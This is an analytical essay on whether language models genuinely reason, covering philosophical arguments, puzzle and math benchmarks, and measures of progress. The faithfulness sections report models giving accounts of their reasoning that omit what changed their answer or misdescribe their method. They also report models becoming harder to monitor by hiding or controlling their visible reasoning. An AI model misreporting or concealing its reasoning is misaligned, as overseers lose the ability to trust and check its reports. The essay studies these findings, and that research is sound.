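The steps in a model's chain of thought may not have produced its answer, even though they appear to show how the model reached it. Similarly, a student who recites a memorized proof can get every line right without deriving any line from the one before. A teacher could detect this by slipping an error into line four and asking the student to continue. A student who was reasoning would run into trouble or notice the error, while one who was reciting would write line five as usual. Researchers can test a model the same way by changing a step in its chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

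A proof checker, a program that verifies every inference in a proof, can establish that the steps justify the new theorem, but not that the model reached the theorem through those steps. Mathematicians' published proofs are also often tidied in ways that hide how they were found, and people can reason without writing anything down. So a model that didn't reach its conclusion through the steps it wrote may still have reasoned, but not in the text it shows.

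### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case that language models lack grounding. It was about models such as BERT and GPT-3, and mainly about the risks of making such models ever larger.

Bender and colleagues start their argument from the idea that a language pairs forms, which are strings of letters or sounds, with meanings. Training text contains only forms, so a model trained on it has no access to the meanings. They write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on tests of understanding, and they cite researchers who showed this by removing accidental cues from the test questions.

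Bender and colleagues attribute the appearance of understanding to readers. People in conversation keep track of what the other person believes and intends. When they read, they form a partial picture of the writer, even a stranger, and they do this just as readily when the text comes from a machine. According to Bender and colleagues, the machine has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind. A language model stitches together forms from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender told the University of Washington that such a model "has no idea what it's saying."

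The claim about intention is fairly secure for the models of 2021, because their training never involved sharing a thought with anybody. The claim about the world is weaker because it relies on inferring what is inside a model from its training data. The Othello study found a representation of the board inside a model that had been given only moves, although a board is much simpler than the world. Later training has also weakened the premise that models learn only from form. A model rewarded for programs that run and correct calculations is learning from something besides human sentences.

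A bigger difficulty with using the argument against reasoning is that it is about meaning. Logicians designed formal logic so that the validity of an inference depends on its form alone. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, and one can see this without knowing what A, B and C are. So even if Bender and colleagues are entirely right about understanding, a model might still make valid deductions.

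The student has counted things since childhood and knows what numbers are, but still can't adapt Euclid's proof. Mathematicians can rely on the proof checker's results even though it has no concept of a number. Grounding matters more in reasoning about the physical world or other people. Working out whether a shelf will hold, for example, requires true premises as well as valid steps.

### Simulated reasoning

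In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that Bender and colleagues were right about early language models, but they think the comparison with parrots fails for models trained to work through problems in writing. Unlike a parrot, such a model gains information from its own output. It can try one approach, find a mistake in what it has written and try another.

They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". On this view, a system that imitates the steps of human reasoning well enough to solve a problem is reasoning, whether or not it understands the steps.

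Kempt and Lavie draw much of their support from how people reason. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, before they grasp any principles. Adults use shortcuts they don't fully understand, and much practical knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to explain how. Kempt and Lavie also find it odd to expect flawless solutions from models on problems that would defeat most people.

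Kempt and Lavie admit that simulated reasoning is brittle. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a badly worded or hostile prompt can easily cause errors. Because a model lacks common sense, it may treat two cases alike when their wording is similar but their causes differ. Felin and Holweg take such failures as a sign that models cannot go beyond their data. Kempt and Lavie reply that a system able to correct itself may be able to do so.

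The weak point in their definition is the phrase "intellectual capacity". If such a capacity requires understanding, they have not shown that models have it. If it doesn't, a calculator produces new information through its own intellectual capacity whenever somebody multiplies two unfamiliar numbers. They could accept that calculators reason a little, or exclude them by requiring self-correction. But chess programs have long tried a line of play, found it bad and gone back to try another, so the definition would still be broad.

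Brittleness is a bigger problem for them than they acknowledge. If reasoning is a kind of behaviour, it consists only in how well the system copes, so a model that fails whenever someone rewords the question is to that extent not reasoning. They can't say that the model has the ability and sometimes slips, as they could if reasoning were a special inner process. They also don't say how often a model may fail and still count as reasoning. Their comparison with children again suggests success on new problems as the test, since we say that a child has learned to reason when she can handle cases nobody has shown her.

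One finding Kempt and Lavie report also fits poorly with their emphasis on imitation. On some tasks, a model did just as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning, although it failed when it had neither. The filler presumably helped by giving the model more computation. They treat this finding as a safety concern because it makes models harder to monitor, but it also means that the model didn't solve those problems by imitating human steps.

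Another reason they give for dropping the word "parrot" is that it may lead the public to underestimate what models can do and what risks they pose. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether models reason. I think their strongest point is the narrower one that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is also the real thing.

### Simulating a storm and simulating a sum

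The philosopher John Searle thought that simulating a mind is never enough to produce one. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the book to match the symbols by their shapes, and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker might have given. Searle concluded that following a program can't by itself amount to understanding, since the man follows one without understanding the questions or his answers.

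John Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He attributed their thinking to physical and chemical powers that a program doesn't supply. He compared the view that running a program is enough for thought to expecting a computer simulation of a storm to make us wet.

Russell and Norvig reply that some simulations are the real thing, such as simulated sums and chess games. Chemists also accepted artificial urea as urea, because it had the right physical properties. But a perfect chemical copy of Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because the wine has to come from the right place. Russell and Norvig say that convention decides whether an artificial version counts as the real thing, and that there is no convention yet for artificial minds.

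What counts as genuine reasoning may not be purely a matter of convention. A storm consists of wind and water, so a program that only calculates where the rain would fall does not produce a storm. But a sum is a relation between numbers, so a program that calculates the answer has actually done the addition. Proving a theorem seems more like addition, because if a model "simulates" a proof and every step is valid, there is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem.

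A determined follower of Searle can reject even this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which a computer's apparent calculation is only "as-if" calculation. On this view, strictly speaking, a calculator doesn't calculate; people calculate with its help. The position is consistent, but no performance could count against it, so its holders are not predicting that models will fail at anything.

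Many critics of Searle argue that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, which would supply some grounding. Searle thought the cameras would only send in more symbols.

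Alan Turing had answered a similar objection in 1950. He pointed out that nobody observes other people's thoughts directly, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle considered this beside the point because he was asking what understanding is, not how we can tell that somebody has it. That seems a fair answer about understanding. But if the rule book contained the rules of logic, the man would pass out valid proofs, and mathematicians outside could use them without settling what he understood.

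### Aeroplanes that do not flap

Like McKay, Russell and Norvig compare thinking machines with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping. They ask whether machines can fly or swim. Most English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but that boats and submarines don't swim, because "swim" suggests moving parts of the body. The Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. The answers depend on how people use the two words, so engineers don't need to care about them. Russell and Norvig suggest that "think" is similar, and that English speakers haven't had thinking machines for long enough to settle its meaning.

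People often pair this with a remark from Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. Dijkstra, a computer scientist, was complaining that the founders of his field had confused it, Turing with this question and John von Neumann with wild analogies between computers and brains. He also attacked the dogma that machines can do whatever we do, only better and more cheaply, so the lecture was not a defence of AI, though the remark is easily read as one. He wanted researchers to stop asking whether machines can think, and he offered no opinion on the answer.

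Hayes and Ford argue that the comparison is about more than words. Early inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings, which was reasonable when nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. On their account, progress came when inventors set functional goals. The Wrights treated lift, stability and steering as separate problems and solved them one at a time. Experiments with artificial wings then revealed the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, and only afterwards could people recognise it in a gull's wing. No aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight, since none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. In a later talk, Ford (2019) argued that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, human or machine, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing.

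This refutes the idea that a machine must resemble a brain to reason. It helps less in deciding whether a given machine reasons, because flight, unlike reasoning, has a public criterion. If a machine stays up under its own power and goes where the pilot steers it, everybody on the ground can see that it is flying without needing a theory of lift, and it doesn't matter how the machine does it.

Whether an answer shows reasoning depends on how it was produced. A student who has memorised a proof can write exactly what a competent mathematician would, but only the mathematician has reasoned it out. A right answer can come from memory or luck, whereas an aeroplane that stays up is flying. Right answers are better evidence of reasoning when the problems are new and varied enough that memory can't supply them. In mathematics and programming, where anyone can check the results, a long record of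 such successes comes quite close to a public criterion for reasoning. Legal and moral reasoning are much further from having one, because competent people disagree about which answers are right.

Ford's comparison also assumes an accepted theory of reasoning, which doesn't yet exist. Engineers know from aerodynamics that a wing needs lift but not feathers. No one has a comparable theory for deciding whether reasoning needs grounding. Hayes and Ford believe computer science supplies one, but Searle denied that, so they can't answer him by assuming it.

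### The seats of the Boeing 747

Brooks has also used flight to warn about learning from the wrong part of a working example. In a parable he published in 1991, researchers working on artificial flight in the 1890s travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 during a flight. They return delighted that artificial flight is possible on a grand scale, and start copying what they saw. They make good progress on tilted seats and double-paned windows, and are sure they will succeed once they work out what plastic is. A few of them, whom Brooks calls connectionists (neural network researchers), saw an engine with its cover off and are preoccupied with it.

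Brooks was mocking AI researchers who started from the most visible achievements of human intelligence, such as language and expert knowledge. He thought they should first build simple robots that could perceive the world and act in it, because evolution had spent far longer on those abilities. The parable seems to fit language models even better. Human text is the visible part of thinking, so a model trained on it might learn to produce similar text without the reasoning behind it, like someone who copies a plane's seats but not its engine.

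The parable does show that copying the visible parts of a working system doesn't guarantee copying the part that makes it work. Similarly, a fluent explanation is poor evidence of the process that produced it.

In Brooks's example, the engine would still leave traces in the cabin. Passengers feel the seats press into their backs during take-off, hear the noise rise before the aircraft climbs, and see the floor tilt in a turn. If the researchers had had to predict all of this, second by second, over thousands of flights, they would have had good reason to work out that something was pushing the aircraft forward, and roughly how hard. Sutskever makes the same argument with the detective novel. Brooks's researchers copied how the cabin looked, and nobody penalised them for wrong predictions. A language model is penalised for them during training, but as the multiplication example showed, shallow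 rules can remove much of the loss.

People seldom write down what everyone already knows from handling objects, so text may contain very little of it. Brooks's solution was to build robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, since software environments such as operating systems and databases are real environments too. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again has some contact with an environment that can expose its mistakes. But that environment contains no physical objects, so if Brooks is right about what text leaves out, models should still do worst on physical common sense that people rarely put into words.

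## Tests of whether large models reason

Most tests of reasoning use mathematics, programming or puzzles, because anyone can check the answers. They mainly test whether a model can correctly answer new problems, and barely test the physical common sense that Brooks had in mind. A few experiments examine whether a model's written steps lead to its answer, or what happens inside the network. The date of a result matters a great deal. In 2024 leading models made mistakes in school arithmetic when problems included irrelevant remarks, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

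### School arithmetic with the details changed

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The questions had been public since 2021, so some may have been in models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test, then tested 25 models on them.

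Changing the names in the questions made little difference to the scores, but changing the numbers lowered them, and adding conditions lowered them further. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Contamination, meaning that the original questions had appeared in the training data, would explain this gap well. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

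Scores also varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for one small model and about 15 for another. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, since every version needs the same reasoning. But chance alone could produce such a spread. Suppose a pupil gets each question right 80% of the time. On tests of 100 questions the pupil's scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 scores would typically beat the worst by about 18. (The gap would be smaller if the pupil always got the easy questions right.)

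The most famous result in "GSM-Symbolic" came from adding an irrelevant remark to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model from Meta subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions like this, one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also fell significantly. Some models didn't improve even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant remark.

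Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". The kiwi mistake does look like that of a student who has memorised answers and struggles when the question changes. A more charitable explanation is that exam questions seldom include irrelevant facts, so models trained on them learn to use every number. That habit helps with exams, but it isn't reasoning about the problem. The models tested are now at least two years old, and it would be surprising if models that solve research-level mathematics still subtracted the small kiwis. However, solving hard problems doesn't directly test whether a model can ignore irrelevant facts.

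### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the rules stay the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It used this puzzle and three others: swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored almost nothing.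 In the Tower of Hanoi, performance began to drop at about eight disks, which take at least 255 moves.

Some details seemed to count against the models more than the failures themselves. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed to get three pairs of people across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training.

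*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the experiment. The clearest mistake was in the river puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had scored models as failing when they didn't solve these versions. This objection is decisive for the larger puzzles, but it doesn't explain the models' failure with three pairs.

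Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen conceded this and inferred that the models stopped earlier than they had to. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. However, there were few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have memorized.

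*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length alone explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still ran into difficulty at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. That task is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over a pair at a time without anyone leaving their partner. The model did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where that method doesn't work.

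### Small errors over many moves

A model's performance can collapse suddenly even if it is still reasoning, because small errors compound over many moves, as they do in a long chain of reasoning. The table shows the chance of finishing the Tower of Hanoi for a model that is equally accurate on every move and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
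|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will almost always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with twelve, even though its accuracy on each move is the same.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Its premise was that a system that really reasons would get worse gradually as puzzles got harder, while one that matches patterns would collapse. It found collapses. But the paper also gives the formula behind the table above, which predicts a collapse from a small, constant error rate, so the collapses are weaker evidence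 that the models were only matching patterns.

Their results still give a useful picture of newer models. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others started failing at the third. In Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved any puzzles, and only at the easiest level. The prompt presented the grid as a single string of 81 characters, and an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure, so some of the Sudoku failures may have little to do with reasoning.

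Memory doesn't explain the failures with the Tower of Hanoi either. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version in which the disks have random labels, so a memorised solution is useless. The prompt also tells the model to choose the disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the position of the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

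A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) told the models the strategy and asked for each move in a fresh prompt that contained only the current position. In the checkers puzzle, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers didn't help, because a model tended to make the same mistake each time.

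With little reasoning time and with voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers on each side and nearly always with 16, but never with 15 or 17. Somebody who understood the strategy would not fail at 15 and succeed at 16. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not explain which moves were hard. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models look eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time up to 16 checkers a side and 80% of the time at 17, which takes 323 moves.

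The Tower of Hanoi has no such hard moves, so voting works much better there. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that has models vote on each move separately and throws out suspicious answers. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Much of the credit belongs to the people who divided up the task, since the models only had to make one move at a time.

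The models in these studies do not reliably solve long puzzles unless someone builds a system around them. They usually have the right method but make mistakes carrying it out, as a person might when writing out a thousand moves. The hard moves are better evidence for the sceptics than the collapse is, because on those moves a model repeatedly fails to follow a rule it has been given.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

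In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into language models' chains of thought, or cut them short, and checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models relied less on the reasoning they had written.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

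These experiments count against treating a chain of thought, good or bad, as proof of whether a model reasoned. Chains of thought have also become less informative in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. To learn how such a model reached its answer, researchers will have to examine its internal workings.

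### Steps inside the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would think of Texas and then of Austin, but a model could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The researchers found internal features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The intermediate step therefore helped produce the answer, although the model never wrote it down. They also found a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the reasoning.

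The model added 36 and 59 in a stranger way, using two pathways. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. This resembles the shallow rules for 17 × 24 described earlier, except that here the rules were enough to determine the answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

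The Dallas result and the internal board in the Othello study are good evidence that a language model can work through an intermediate step instead of looking up the answer. The Dallas result meets the standard of the right internal process about as directly as any experiment has. But it covers two steps in a small model, and the researchers' tools satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition result suggests that even a correct answer to a new sum may come from an unexpected method.

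### New mathematics

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from problems whose solutions could not have been in any model's training data. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

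OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 questions, which raises a worry about contamination. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from access, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite, with scores of 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but it shows no sign of cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4, according to OpenAI figures that Vellum reproduces, so high scores don't depend on OpenAI's access either. However, FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and a right answer can come from an argument with gaps.

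Proofs of open problems don't have this weakness. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean. It would be hard to describe the proof as a recombination of familiar sentences, because Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that it introduces a completely new construction.

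The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

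Kevin Buzzard had set out beforehand what to check in such a proof: the formal statement has to match the real hypothesis, the code has to run and prove that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. The Lean community made these checks within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The checks established that the proof is correct but not why it works, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting its ideas.

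It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the months-long search, which began with an easier version of the problem, and that Alpöge credits Claude with an important idea near the end. An unreleased version of Claude that Anthropic had earlier set to work on the hypothesis failed to prove it, but raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

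Other results are clearer evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres notes. The origin of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, however, was disputed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumours among mathematicians about where it came from and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The dispute matters because a proof is evidence of a model's reasoning only if the model found it.

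If the standard is correct answers to new problems, these results are about as strong as anyone could have asked for in advance. Contamination can't explain them, because there was no solution to copy. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but so would a human proof. A few lucky guesses could not have gotten 17 million lines past a proof checker. Anyone who still denies that models reason about mathematics has to use a different standard, such as understanding. The title of Aaronson's post about the Riemann proof said that "the stochastic parrots" had apparently proved it.

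### Games without instructions

Mathematics has an enormous literature, so a sceptic can ask how models cope with problems they have read nothing about. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests aim to measure this. In the first two versions, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, then applies the rule to a new grid, which takes little prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version. For each task in the second version, at least two untrained members of the public found the solution, though a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

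The third version consists of small computer games without instructions. The player must explore, find out how the game works, guess its goal and plan how to reach it (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores from 2026, among many others.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
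| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, GPT-5.6 had almost mastered the grid puzzles but was nearly helpless in an unfamiliar game (top row), so its skill hadn't carried over. Somebody could have read this as showing that the sceptics were right, but GPT-6 closed the gap between the two tests within two months. Inkling 2 Small had the same gap in November. High scores on one kind of puzzle are therefore weak evidence of a general ability to reason, even when each puzzle is new.

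Part of that jump came from the way the test was set up. In ARC Prize's standard arrangement a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as the game goes on. In the other arrangement, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the same high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% under the first arrangement and 99.9% under the second, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score with notes alone was 62.7%. This comparison also bears on written steps. If the chain of thought were only decoration, losing it would have done no harm. (The second arrangement also condenses long histories, so the reasoning may not deserve all the credit.)

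GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions of those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Sutskever's complaint that models need far more practice than people is not true within these games, though Astra had a vast amount of training before playing them.

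Astra's notes look like the work of something that keeps track of a situation. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the order of its planned actions. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which everyday problems often lack.

### Tasks that take people hours

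The evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026) quotes METR's figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This refers to how long people take, and the model may finish much faster.

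In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models go wrong within a few hundred moves of a children's puzzle. The main difference is probably that a model writing a program can run it, see that it fails and fix it, whereas the puzzle experiments forbade outside tools and a single wrong move spoiled the solution. Together, the two findings suggest that models reason well when something exposes their errors and less reliably otherwise.

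A success rate of one half is also a low bar for reliability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share the graph of METR's results as if it showed how soon AI could replace knowledge workers, although it measures software engineering. Epoch AI likewise cautions that it found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Progress may be slower in subjects where the right answer is harder to determine.

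### What leading models still get wrong

The best models of late 2026 often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and declined questions combined. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. At that rate, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would answer about 24 of the rest wrongly and decline about 16.

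In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because the models used different reasoning settings, but the low figures show that guessing is avoidable in language models.

Part of reasoning well is recognising when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. A model that guesses on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly is poor at this, although not knowing a fact isn't itself a failure of reasoning. This weakness matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects bad guesses, than in medicine or law.

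Some high scores also fall when researchers remove familiar material from a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests finding and exploiting security flaws, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39% on a rebuilt version without past flaws. The new problems may simply be harder, but one of the world's strongest models showed the same kind of drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in school arithmetic.

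## How much of the progress came from scale

Language models improved greatly between 2020 and late 2026, but this supports the scaling argument only to the extent that scaling caused the improvement. Developers trained larger models on more text. They also found better algorithms, selected better data, added reinforcement learning, let models work longer on each question and gave them tools. People disagree about how much scaling contributed, partly because some mean larger pretraining runs by "scaling" and others mean any increase in compute.

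### Larger runs and better algorithms

More compute lowers the loss along the curves described earlier. A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute, so researchers measure algorithms by how much compute they save. A method that needs half as much has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a gain of about 3.5 from three such methods combined in a small model. Developers' "effective compute" is the compute they used multiplied by the gain from their algorithms.

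Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results to estimate the contributions of compute and algorithms, and concluded that compute had contributed more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that between 2012 and 2023 algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, while compute grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in factors of ten, compute supplied roughly 60% of the combined growth. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, though. Better algorithms could have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance as often as every 2 months or as rarely as every 22.

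Researchers can't observe the quality of algorithms directly, so they infer it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually assume a formula such as C = A × T, where C is a model's capability, T is its training compute and A is the quality of its algorithms. They measure C and T, then attribute to A any growth in C that T doesn't explain. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, from the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The method works only if a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor at every level of training compute.

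Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvement, the transformer, saves more compute at harder targets. They trained small networks with and without various improvements, most of which saved less than half the compute. The transformer saved much more. The LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target for the loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023, they reconstructed a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's about how much text to use accounted for another 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and their reconstruction leaves a factor of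 more than six unexplained.

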